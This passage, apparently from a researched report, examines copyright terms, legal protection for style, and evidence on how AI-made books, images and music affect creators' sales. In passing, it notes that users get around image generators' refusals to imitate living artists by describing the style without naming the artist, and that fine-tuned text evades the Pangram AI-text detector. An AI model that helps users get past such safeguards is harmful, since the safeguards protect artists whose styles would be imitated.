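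Counts of editions are therefore poor evidence that expiry gets old books read. But Liebowitz acknowledges that his comparison also has a weakness, because his copyrighted titles are newer and readers in 2004 may simply have preferred the novels of the 1930s to those of the 1900s. Print sales also leave out people who now read free copies online. Free copies may even help publishers. *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works* (Nagaraj and Reimers, 2023) found that Google's book-scanning project increased sales of physical books, partly because readers discovered them online and partly because small publishers brought out new editions.

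Liebowitz deliberately leaves out new works based on old ones, where there is better evidence that copyright hinders them. Google scanned issues of the magazine *Baseball Digest*, whose issues from before 1964 had lapsed into the public domain. In *Does Copyright Affect Reuse?*, Nagaraj (2017) examined how Wikipedia's editors used the scans. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, pages about moderately famous players who started before 1964 cited the magazine almost twice as often as pages about later players and had an average of 1.78 images, compared with 0.92. Nagaraj estimates that copyright reduced traffic to the affected pages by 20%.

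Copyright restricted the reuse of images more than text, because an editor can reword a magazine's facts but can't do the same with a photograph. AI models are very good at rewording text and increasingly good at making new pictures, so copyright is likely to restrict their users less than it restricted those editors.

### Learning now, adapting later

Someone who wants to publish a sequel to a new novel without permission may have to wait more than a century for the copyright to expire. But an AI developer can train a model on the same novel in its first year, either with a licence or on the view that the law doesn't require one, so the novelist may face lawful imitations almost immediately.

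AI could also make expiry more valuable. Turning a 1930 novel into an animated film used to require a studio's budget as well as the rights. As animation gets cheaper, permission makes up a larger share of the cost of adapting a book still under copyright, so books whose copyright has expired become more attractive to adapt. Expiry may then affect living authors more, since they will compete with many cheap versions of old favourites.

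### Models trained on free text

Developers can avoid the dispute over permission by training only on public-domain works and on text whose owners have released it for anyone to use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) assembles eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources. Two models trained on this text, with seven billion parameters each, performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power. The Llama models date from 2023, so the result shows that such text can produce a useful model, but not that it could produce one of today's best.

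Freely usable text for training models is in short supply, especially in languages other than English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) combines 41 sources into 154.56 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and describes the result as the largest collection of openly licensed German text so far. The age of the text is also a problem. The cultural part of *Common Corpus* (2025), another large collection, consists of public-domain works, many from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries or earlier. Its creators hope that old books will give models a livelier style, and they record when each work was written so that developers can build a model with any cutoff date.

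*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model trained on English text published before 1931, the US copyright cutoff for 2026. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. Its training data contains nothing about the Second World War, transistors or Python programming, as AI Beat (2026) notes. It does worse overall than a model of the same size trained on the modern web, but about equally well at basic language and arithmetic, according to Particle.news' *Talkie, a 13B 'Vintage' AI Trained on Pre-1931 Texts*. Part of the shortfall comes from errors in scanning old print, which better software could fix, but only newer text can supply the missing knowledge of the past century.

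Openly licensed text supplies much of the modern knowledge that public-domain books lack, but few living novelists release their books this way. A model trained only on free text would probably have learned from plenty of recent science but relatively little recent fiction, which would make it worse at imitating novelists who are trying to earn a living. Its developers would also pay those novelists nothing. If such models became good enough for most purposes, developers could offer less for books that require a paid license.

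### Proposals to change the term

The simplest proposal is a shorter term. A 2022 bill by US senator Josh Hawley would have restored a 28-year term, renewable once, for a maximum of 56 years. Congress did not pass it, and it would have conflicted with the Berne Convention's minimum of life plus 50 years. World Trade Organization rules include most of Berne's requirements, so a country that broke them could face trade sanctions. Berne governs how a country treats foreign works, so Congress could shorten the term for American works alone. American authors would then have weaker rights in the United States than French authors, and few legislators seem likely to vote for that.

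Requiring owners to renew their copyrights would free the works that nobody is selling and leave the rest protected. Owners renewed only 7% of books in 1958–59, when US law still required renewal, according to figures that TeleRead reproduces. In a 2023 paper, Liebowitz, who thinks that copyright helps old books sell, favours letting owners renew indefinitely. In the journal version, *Have We Misunderstood Copyright?*, he recommends exploring systems that let owners choose whether to renew. Indefinite renewal would have to satisfy the US Constitution's requirement that copyright last for "limited Times".

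Berne also forbids countries to make foreign authors register or renew to keep their rights during the minimum term. But the United States and the EU protect works for 20 years longer than Berne generally requires, and they could require renewal for those extra years. Maria Pallante, then head of the US Copyright Office, suggested something similar in 2013. Renewal would come far too late to affect a living author's income, but AI developers could use the resulting register of current owners to find out whom to pay for old books.

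A legislature could instead keep the ordinary term but set a shorter one for training. For example, authors might control training on a book for ten years, after which any developer could use it, while unauthorised copies and sequels remained illegal. If licence income faded by 10% a year, as in the earlier example of book sales, ten years would capture about 78% of the value of a permanent training right at a 5% discount rate. Berne allows exceptions to the copying right only in special cases that don't conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the author. As paid training licences become more common, it will be harder to argue that free training meets those conditions.

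Creators can reply that any shorter term would weaken their bargaining position. A developer that expects to get a book free in a few years can offer little for it now, or wait. The 78% figure may also be too high, because training income may not fade the way sales do. Developers buy text in bulk, and a forgotten novel from 1995 may teach a model as much about storytelling as a current bestseller. With a flat 28-year term, everything published up to 1997 would already be free to train on, including most of the backlist that publishers could otherwise license.

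That objection is strongest for authors who still control their old books and can find a buyer for the training rights. It is weak when nobody can trace a book's owner, because the developer then has no one to pay.

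## Imitating a style without copying the text

A novelist whose copyright has a century left can sue someone who copies her sentences, but not someone who writes a different story in her style. US courts treat style, genre and technique as ideas, which copyright law does not protect. In *Douglas v. Osteen* (2009), for example, a federal appeals court held that copyright does not cover a writing style or literary method.

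The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024) summarizes the reasons for not protecting style. A style is usually hard to define separately from a particular work, so nobody could tell in advance what one writer owned. Later writers also need to use existing styles. If Dashiell Hammett had owned the hard-boiled detective style, Raymond Chandler would have needed his permission to write *The Big Sleep*.

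### How courts compare two works

A copyright owner who sues must show that the defendant copied from the work and that the two works are "substantially similar" in their protected expression. In California and other western states, federal courts require the owner to pass two tests of similarity, which the Ninth Circuit set out in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026). The "extrinsic" test compares the works after filtering out everything copyright leaves free, such as ideas and stock situations. Under the "intrinsic" test, the works must strike an ordinary person as similar in their "total concept and feel". The wording differs elsewhere, but the tests used by appeals courts in New York and Denver also involve filtering, according to the legal site HHR Art Law.

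If someone used AI to write a novel with a famous author's short sentences and gloomy mood but new characters and a new plot, readers might well think it had the same feel. The author would still lose a copyright suit, because the extrinsic test excludes sentence length and mood, leaving no shared expression to compare.

The line between style and protected expression is not always clear. In 1970 the Ninth Circuit held that a greeting card could be protected as a whole, even though its phrases were too ordinary to protect separately, because its combination of words, pictures and layout was original. The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel argues that some of what people call style is this kind of combination and can extend over several works. Pamela Samuelson, another copyright scholar, replies that a style visible only across several works is far too abstract to own. Even if courts sided with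 Sobel, the main beneficiaries would be authors with very unusual habits, and a competent writer of conventional thrillers would gain little.

Juries can also reject claims over much closer copying. In *Sedlik*, a tattoo artist traced a photograph of Miles Davis to make a stencil, and her shop advertised the tattoo as "100% exactly the same as the reference". The jury found that the tattoo and the photograph were not substantially similar, and the appeals court let the verdict stand. Two of the three judges wrote that they would have found infringement had precedent allowed it. They want to drop the "concept and feel" test, partly because the statute denies protection to concepts. Dropping the test would have helped this photographer, but it would not give authors more control over style, because courts would still filter out unprotected elements such as style when comparing works.

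### What imitation used to cost

Someone who copies a book avoids the work of writing it, but a human who imitated an author's style still had to write a new book. A novel in the style of Stephen King took about as long to write as any other, and few people could do it well. The time and skill required gave authors some protection that the law did not.

Writers and artists told the Copyright Office that AI has removed this protection, because it can produce almost unlimited imitations on request. An anonymous artist reported that in November 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation of her style.

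Cheap imitation could also bring competition to authors whose loyal readerships were previously too small for most imitators to bother with. In the earlier example, a novel that cost $60,000 to create had to sell 6,000 copies to break even. If AI cut an imitator's cost to $10,000, most of it for human editing, 1,000 copies would be enough.

### An experiment with 50 authors

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested whether AI imitations are good enough to compete. They preregistered the experiment, filing their hypotheses and methods in advance.

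Researchers chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang, and hired 28 writers to imitate them in passages of up to 450 words. Nearly all the writers were students or graduates of leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. For each passage, they received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what should happen. Three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were given the same instructions.

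The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living. They bought the ebooks, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then trained the model to turn each summary back into the author's prose. They kept the passages used in the contest out of the training data, and checked that the model had not reproduced the books word for word.

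The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged the passages, but no writer judged their own work. They saw a human passage and an AI passage side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style. They made 10,920 judgments in all.

| Judges and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Share choosing AI | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Share choosing AI |
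|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| MFA-trained, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

An odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI passage. The ratio divides the odds of picking the AI passage by the odds of picking the human one, which makes the preference look stronger than it was. If a share p of readers picks the AI passage, the ratio is (p / (1 − p))². A ratio of 5.42 therefore means that 70% of readers chose the AI passage, not that five times as many chose it as chose the human one. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the percentages for fine-tuned models, and this formula gives approximate percentages for prompting.

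When the AI was only prompted, trained writers clearly preferred the human passages, while general readers thought the AI wrote better. After fine-tuning, both groups favoured the AI on both questions. But the writers' preference on quality was modest, and general readers agreed little with one another about which passages were good.

Fine-tuning also made the AI text hard to detect. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and none of the human ones. Fine-tuning seems to remove some of the traits that make AI prose detectable, such as frequent clichés.

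Models fine-tuned on relatively small bodies of work did about as well as those fine-tuned on the work of prolific authors. This suggests that authors can be easy to imitate even without a long career, although the experiment did not test anyone with only one book.

The median cost of fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words of raw text was $81 an author. The MFA-trained writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. To produce a novel, someone would still have to plan the story, join the passages together and edit the result, and the $81 doesn't cover that work.

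The experiment has other limits. A 450-word passage can show whether a model can imitate an author's voice, but not whether it can sustain a plot or develop a character over 300 pages. The AI and the human writers worked from summaries of real passages by the authors, so neither had to decide what should happen. The fine-tuned results come from many readers' judgments of only 30 AI passages, one for each author.

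A further limit, which matters more for authors' incomes, is that readers compared the AI with other writers imitating Atwood, not with Atwood herself, so the results don't show that readers would choose the imitation over a real Atwood novel. They do show that AI can beat a talented human imitator over a page, which is strong evidence that the protection authors had because imitation was slow and costly is weakening.

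### Newer models and longer texts

The three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. In a blind *New York Times* quiz from March 2026, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. The result supports the finding about general readers, though people who choose to take a newspaper quiz are not a representative sample.

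*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) looked at how people made their choices. The paper draws on the same 28 writers, so it does not independently replicate the result. General readers mostly praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow, while the writers paid more attention to narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. Many of the 21 writers interviewed after learning that they had preferred AI passages said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

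Models still have trouble imitating ordinary people's writing styles through prompting alone. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested whether six newer models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could write new reviews in the style of 100 Amazon reviewers when given samples of their writing. Software measured whether each imitation was as close to the reviewer's own writing as two genuine reviews by one person usually are. Most models struggled. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it reused whole sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors repeat themselves. A novelist whose text was reused this way might have a copyright claim. The study used no human judges, so it can't show whether readers would have noticed the difference.

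*Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) reports a small test that compared AI scripts with original human work rather than with the work of hired imitators. A professional screenwriter preferred the AI version in nine of 15 pairs. A coin toss would favor the AI at least that often about 30% of the time, so the result shows little more than that the AI versions were not obviously worse.

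Humans have so far done better against AI in longer passages. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 avid readers compared professional and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts from recent Japanese, Polish and French books. They preferred the human translations, and the quality of the AI ones varied much more within a single book. Translation should be easier for AI than imitating an author, because the plot and characters are already there, so this result is a good reason not to assume that AI's success with 450 words would extend to a whole novel.

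Someone buying a picture may not need a perfect imitation. Illustrators can consider AI images in their styles failures even when other people are ready to use them in place of the illustrators' work, according to research by Porquet and colleagues that Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite. For example, a magazine that needs a picture by tomorrow may well accept one that would embarrass the imitated artist.

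### The case for and against owning a style

Authors who want a right in style argue that the difficulty of imitation used to protect them, and that the law should now provide that protection instead. This is a serious argument under the incentive theory of copyright, because a writer may spend ten years developing a voice that others can now exploit with very little effort.

One reply is that human authors learn by imitation too. Nobody suggests that the 28 writers paid to copy other people's styles in the experiment broke the law. Chakrabarty and colleagues answer that "humans read; AI systems copy", since a developer has to copy books to train a model. That is a real legal difference, but it concerns how the model was made and gives no reason to treat the finished imitation differently. A developer who had paid for every book in the training data could still sell imitations of their authors.

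A right in style would also burden the creators it was meant to help. Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Copyright Office that later creators need to be able to build on earlier styles. The point is sound, although Google has an obvious interest in making it. A new crime writer might face claims from dozens of established ones, and would have trouble proving that nobody owned a common way of writing dialogue.

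Authors might not keep the right to their own style. Publishers and record companies often acquire copyrights by contract, and a company that owned an author's style could stop the author from using it elsewhere. In the 1980s, the company that owned one of the musician John Fogerty's old songs sued him because a new song of his sounded too much like it. Fogerty won, but he might well have lost if the law had protected style.

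Others reply that buyers care who made a work. Fans of a novelist may want her next book because it is hers, and a perfect imitation would not satisfy them. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a lawsuit by authors over AI training, thought that an established writer such as Agatha Christie would lose few sales to AI, while unknown writers might never get noticed. Chakrabarty and colleagues disagree about famous authors, because readers in their experiment liked imitations of very distinctive voices. But those readers did not know who had written what, so the experiment did not measure how much they value an author's name. Even readers who prefer human authors might buy an AI novel if it were much cheaper.

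Adobe, which makes design software and AI image tools, has proposed a narrower right, the Federal Anti-Impersonation Right Act. It would let artists sue people who intentionally use AI to imitate their personal style or likeness for commercial gain. It would not cover imitation done without AI, and a prompt that named the artist would be good evidence of intent. Courts would still have to decide what counts as an artist's personal style. The law would also treat two similar pictures differently depending on whether AI was used, which will become harder to justify as more artists use AI themselves.

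The Copyright Office decided in 2024 not to recommend a legal right in style, but said it might reconsider if existing laws proved inadequate. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that AI companies could instead block requests to imitate particular authors. OpenAI designed its image generator DALL·E 3 to refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist. Users can easily get around such blocks by describing the style without naming the artist, and the blocks don't affect privately fine-tuned models. Another suggestion is to require sellers to label AI-made works, which would at least let buyers who care about the author take that into account.

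### Voice, likeness and name

Copyright in a sound recording does not stop anyone from making a new recording that imitates the singer, but many US states recognise a "right of publicity", which lets people control commercial uses of their identity. In 1988 a federal appeals court allowed Bette Midler to sue Ford over an advertisement in which another singer imitated her voice.

Publicity rights sometimes come close to protecting style. A federal court in Texas has treated a musician's "performing style" as part of his identity, while a federal court in New York refused to read New York law so broadly. The Copyright Office suggests that the law may be undeveloped because near-perfect imitation was not widely available until recently.

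On June 18, 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). The act targets unauthorised AI deepfakes (Manfredi, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*, 2026). On September 30, Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt by Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the act's sponsors, to pass a bill that would let people sue over AI deepfakes (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

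The EFF opposes the act, arguing in *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026) that it would add another layer of internet censorship instead of dealing with the real privacy harms of AI replicas. Parody and commentary are most at risk, because a website that fears a lawsuit may remove whatever someone complains about.

Deciding how long such a right should last raises the same problem as setting the copyright term. The Copyright Office recommended protection during a person's lifetime and saw no need for more. If Congress wanted to include heirs, the Office would start with a term of less than 20 years after death, compared with copyright's 70. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor, warned the Office that a longer right might lead companies to invest in digital versions of dead stars rather than in new performers. The Office also recommended letting people license their voice and likeness but not sell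 the right itself, which would avoid Fogerty's problem.

These laws are more useful to performers than to novelists. A replica can directly replace the voice that an audiobook narrator or singer sells, but the laws would not cover a novelist's "voice", which is a way of writing. Novelists get more help from laws against passing off, which means misleading buyers about who made a product. Someone who sells an AI-written thriller as a new Stephen King novel breaks these laws even if every sentence is original. The Authors Guild wants a specific ban on using an author's name in connection with AI-generated material without permission. That ban could also cover sellers who advertise a book as "in the style of" a living writer.

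Moral rights give authors a little more protection in some countries. British law, for example, lets people sue when someone falsely names them as the author of a work. The right to object to harmful changes applies only to the author's own work, so Atwood could not use it against a publisher that sells a new novel in her style under another name.

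## What AI-made works have done to creators' sales and output

The law allows most imitation of style, so an author's losses depend on whether people buy AI-made works instead of human ones. Sales and usage records are better evidence of this than blind tests, in which readers often liked AI prose but weren't spending their own money. The records for books are the most detailed, but the two largest studies of Amazon's ebooks reach different conclusions about how human authors are doing.

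### Three times as many ebooks

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) counts the new English-language ebooks that appeared on Amazon each month. The number rose from about 100,000 a month between 2020 and mid-2022 to more than 300,000 by late 2025. Between the busiest months of 2022 and 2025, new travel books increased ninefold, self-help fivefold and romance threefold, but literature and fiction increased by only 30%.

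The two economists then ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of the books through Pangram, the AI-text detector used in the 50-author experiment. It detected almost no AI text in books from before 2023. In the table, the number of books without AI text is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Year | New ebooks | Share with AI text | Books without AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | About 0% | 1.29 million |
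| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million |

Books with AI text account for about 90% of the growth between 2022 and 2025. The supply of books without it barely changed.

Most of the AI books had few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for them, so they used the number of reader ratings, which correlates fairly well with sales in older Amazon data. Adjusted for age, books with AI text received 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. They also averaged 4.2 stars, compared with 4.5 for the other books.

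Much of this gap reflects who uses AI. Newcomers and authors whose earlier books had attracted few readers were more likely to adopt it. Among books by the same author, those with AI text received about 35% fewer ratings in 2023 and 29% fewer in 2025. The smaller gap in 2025 suggests that the tools are getting better.

### What readers gained

Readers can benefit even when the average book gets worse. Suppose a category grows from 1,000 new books a month to 3,000, and all but 50 of the extra books are bad. The average falls, but readers have 50 more good books to choose from. Reimers and Waldfogel found a similar pattern in which new books ranked below the top 200 in each category and month were more popular than books at the same ranks had been before, although the top 200 were not.

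They estimated consumer surplus, which is what books are worth to readers beyond the price they pay. Their model infers how much readers like each book from its share of the market. AI books raised the surplus from new releases by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025, even though they made up more than half of new releases in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3% to 10% depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. It would also be lower if some authors who used AI would otherwise have written their books without it, because the calculation assumes those books would not exist.

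In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel did not use AI detection and calculated that language models could eventually raise the surplus by a quarter to a half. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from NBER, the research organisation that published the paper, puts the gain at about 5% given the actual growth in releases and 10% if releases stayed at three times their old level. These figures measure slightly different things, and the May version is better because it separates AI books from the others. But the estimate has changed so much within months that it supports little more than the view that readers have gained modestly.

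Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,650 ebooks released since 2008 in eight narrow subcategories, including world history and "romantasy" (romantic fantasy). Authors who debuted between 2010 and 2022 published at a steady rate until mid-2023, after allowing for how output normally changes over a career. From 2024 they published more. The flood of AI books has therefore not driven these authors out as a group, although some may have quit while others sped up, perhaps by using AI themselves. Reimers and Waldfogel counted the authors' books but did not measure their income.

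### What self-published novels earned

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) did have sales figures for *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. One of the five biggest publishers gave them daily Amazon data for 14,419 self-published genre novels, including romances, thrillers and fantasies, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of every book through Pangram, an AI-text detector. They were looking for market dilution, the loss of sales when a flood of new works competes with existing ones without copying their expression. Courts have begun to consider this harm in lawsuits over AI training.

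The table covers each book's pre-orders and roughly its first three months on sale.

| Share of the text flagged as AI | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

On average, a book with more than 25% AI text earned about half as much as a book with none. The pattern changes little with a different cutoff. At 50%, AI books made up 15% of all books and earned 7% of the revenue.

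By the second quarter of 2026, books with more than 25% AI text accounted for about a fifth of sales in the sample, up from almost none in early 2023. They also made up 31% of the books newly entering the top 25 in their genre. These rankings include only books in the sample, so they differ from Amazon's own bestseller lists.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that books without AI text earned less as well. Among those that sold at least one copy, average launch revenue was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. Poor sales of AI books can't explain this drop, because the comparison excludes those books. Average launch revenue rose by 35% in the genre group that includes fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI text arrived latest and spread least.

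### Growth from an empty shelf

Some of the study's most dramatic figures are much weaker evidence. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the catalogue of released books grew 38-fold, the number of books that sold anything in a quarter grew 19-fold, and quarterly revenue grew only 9-fold. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the supply of books grew faster than spending on them.

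The catalogue's 38.3-fold growth overstates the increase in new releases, because the sample contains no books from before 2023 and so starts nearly empty. Even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the catalogue would have grown 13-fold by the thirteenth quarter. Quarterly releases averaged about 2.9 times their initial level (38.3 divided by 13), which is still a large increase.

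Revenue would also grow more slowly than the number of titles in any sample built this way, because books earn less as they age. Suppose the same number of books is released every quarter, and each book earns half as much every quarter as it did in the quarter before. By the 13th quarter, there are 13 times as many books on sale as in the first, but total revenue has only doubled. Revenue per title has fallen by about 85%, even without AI. The launch comparison deserves far more weight because it measures every book at the same age.

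Even that comparison is observational, since nobody assigned AI books to some genres and not others. Readers might have spent less on new ebooks in 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that a general slump would have affected fantasy too. One exception is weak evidence against a slump, because demand for fantasy could have been growing on its own.

They also report that books without AI text held 88% of the top 25 places where AI books were rarest and 63% where they were most common. Some of this difference arises because the shares must add up to 100%, so if many AI books enter and a few succeed, the others must hold a smaller share. AI text also became more common over time, so the figures mix differences between genres with changes between years.

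Revenue may also have fallen because the most successful novelists started using a little AI, so their high revenue no longer counted in the group without AI text. Reimers and Waldfogel found that successful authors were less likely to adopt AI, which is a reason to doubt this explanation. Dilution is the most plausible explanation for a fall across seven genres during such an influx. The study can't show how much of the fall dilution explains, and it includes no books from before ChatGPT, so it has no data on what such novels earned in a market without AI.

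### Why the two studies differ

| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books | New English-language ebooks of all kinds, 2020–2025 | Self-published genre novels, January 2023 to March 2026 |
| Books that hardly sold | Included | Mostly excluded |
| Text checked | 1,000-word preview | Full text |
| What counts as an AI book | Any AI text in the preview | More than 25% of the text |
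| Measure of success | Ratings, projected to six years after release | Copies sold and revenue, mostly in the first three months |
| Result for human authors | Output rose and ratings per book held steady | Revenue per book fell in seven of eight genres |

The two studies covered different sets of books, which explains much of the gap between 53% AI books in one and 20% in the other. Reimers and Waldfogel include many books that nobody bought, as well as travel and computing titles, where AI text is most common. Fiction is among the categories with the least AI text. If dilution depends on the number of AI books, human authors of travel guides may have lost more than novelists, but the July study did not cover travel guides.

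Previews also give a rougher measure of AI use than full texts do, because they don't show AI passages that come later in a book or whether a novel with an AI-written opening is entirely AI-written.

Ratings and revenue can move differently too. A novel may have as many readers as before but earn less because its price has fallen. Much of the ratings data for recent books is also projected. A book released in December 2025 had only about four months to collect ratings, so Reimers and Waldfogel scaled its count up to six years using the rates at which older books were gaining ratings. If new competition makes books fade faster, that method could miss it.

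The main results are compatible. A novelist who used to publish one book a year that earned $10,000 might now publish two that earn $6,000 each. Her output would have doubled and her income would have risen by 20%, but her revenue per book would have fallen by 40%. If each book takes as long to write as before, she would also earn 40% less per hour.

Both studies depend on Pangram, so they share its errors. It missed nearly all the fine-tuned passages in the 50-author experiment. A newer version is better at detecting disguised AI text, but some of the books classed as human could still be the work of skilled AI users. Pangram less often mistakes human text for AI, with a published false-positive rate of 0.04%. If that rate applied independently to each of 200 passages in a novel, about 8% of entirely human novels would be placed in the group with up to 25% AI text, and almost none would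 exceed 25%.

### Subscriptions and rare phrases

Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, lets readers borrow any number of its books for a monthly fee. Amazon pays authors from a shared fund based on pages read, so AI books compete with other books for the same money. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that books without AI text had a smaller lead in sales and revenue in genres where more titles were in the service. The lead over books with more than 25% AI text was about 8.5 percentage points smaller on both measures.

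One likely reason is that subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author. But the comparison covers only a few groups of genres, and the data don't separate borrowing from buying, so some other feature of those genres could be responsible.

The same study searched the bestselling books for expressions of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. One example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture." Such expressions covered 45.0% of the words in the 50 top-earning books with more than 25% AI text, 37.7% in the 50 top earners without AI text, and 19.1% in 200 novels that had won or been nominated for literary prizes.

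Coverage also rose with revenue among the AI books, by 7.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in revenue. Coverage had no clear relationship with revenue among the books without AI text, though the difference between the two trends is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

AI models may have learned these phrases from novels in their training data, and Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the successful books gain commercially from recombining them. The measure cannot show that a book contains text copied from any particular author. Human-written bestsellers were also much closer to the AI books than to the prizewinners, so much of the overlap probably reflects the usual style of popular genre fiction. Some of the matching volumes in Google Books may themselves contain AI text.

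### Stock photographs and illustrations

Stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and publishers license, offer a better test of cause and effect. In December 2022 one of the largest marketplaces announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, but would not accept any that featured real brands.

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) used this rule to compare 1,445 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names. Other changes on the platform should have affected both groups. From the seventh month after the announcement, the ordinary markets had changed relative to the branded ones as follows:

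| Monthly measure | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | −20% |
| Active contributors | +89% | −22% |
| New images that sold | +48% | −32% |

Buyers accepted AI pictures as substitutes. The marketplace charges the same for every image and gives the contributor a third of the net price, so when sales of new images made without AI fell by about a third, contributors as a group earned about a third less from them. Some contributors who were no longer counted as making these images may have switched to AI rather than left. The losses could also be overstated if photographers moved from tennis balls to branded subjects, which would increase activity in the comparison group. Goldberg and Lam got broadly similar results when they matched the two groups in other ways.

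Uploads of images made without AI fell by about 17% in markets for pictures of people, compared with 23% in other markets. The marketplace requires a signed release from anyone shown in a picture, which may be easier to provide for a photographer with a real model than for someone generating faces. Photographers fared worst in small, specialised markets, and production in some of these shifted almost entirely to AI.

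The average quality of new images rose, judging by a model trained to predict which images would sell. Images made without AI also improved slightly, probably because weaker contributors had left. Both changes would make the marketplace better for buyers. These results come from the image generators of 2023, which were much worse than today's.

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found a similar decline on Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art. After a prominent image generator launched, illustrators who did not use AI as their main tool uploaded less, and viewers bookmarked their work less often. The decline was greater among illustrators who drew characters from franchises for which AI users had uploaded many images. Many of these illustrators responded by drawing from more franchises. Comic artists suffered less because a comic needs the same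 style from panel to panel, which image generators struggled to maintain. This advantage may shrink as the generators become more consistent.

### Music that few people play

The French streaming service Deezer has published the most detailed figures on AI music. It was receiving 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. The later figures in the table come from that report, from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* and from PCWPlus.hu's *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

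| Date of figures | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of all streams | Fraudulent share of AI streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% | Up to 70% |
| April 2026 | About 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% | About 85% |
| July 2026 | About 90,000 | Over half on June's busiest days | 1–3% | Up to 85% (in 2025) |

Streaming fraud works because services pool royalties and divide them according to plays, as the law firm Venable (2026) explains. If a service has $1 million to share among 100 million plays, each play earns one cent. Someone who uploads AI tracks and uses software to play them 5 million times cuts the value of every play to about 0.95 cents. Every other musician on the service loses nearly 5% of their royalties, including those whose music sounds nothing like the AI tracks.

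Deezer excludes the fraud it detects from its royalty calculations. If 85% of plays of AI tracks are fraudulent, genuine plays of them make up only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams, so AI tracks can't yet be taking much income from musicians on Deezer. Musicians risk losing more on services that detect less of the fraud.

The number of AI tracks uploaded is a poor measure of demand. By October 2026, Deezer had kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations and was preparing a switch to hide them from searches (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). People do sometimes save this music without realising it is AI-generated. In a survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's own data showed that 57% of people had some (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*).

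Streaming figures such as Deezer's also leave out commissioned music. A shop or advertiser that once paid a composer for background music may now generate it with AI.

### Freelance and salaried work

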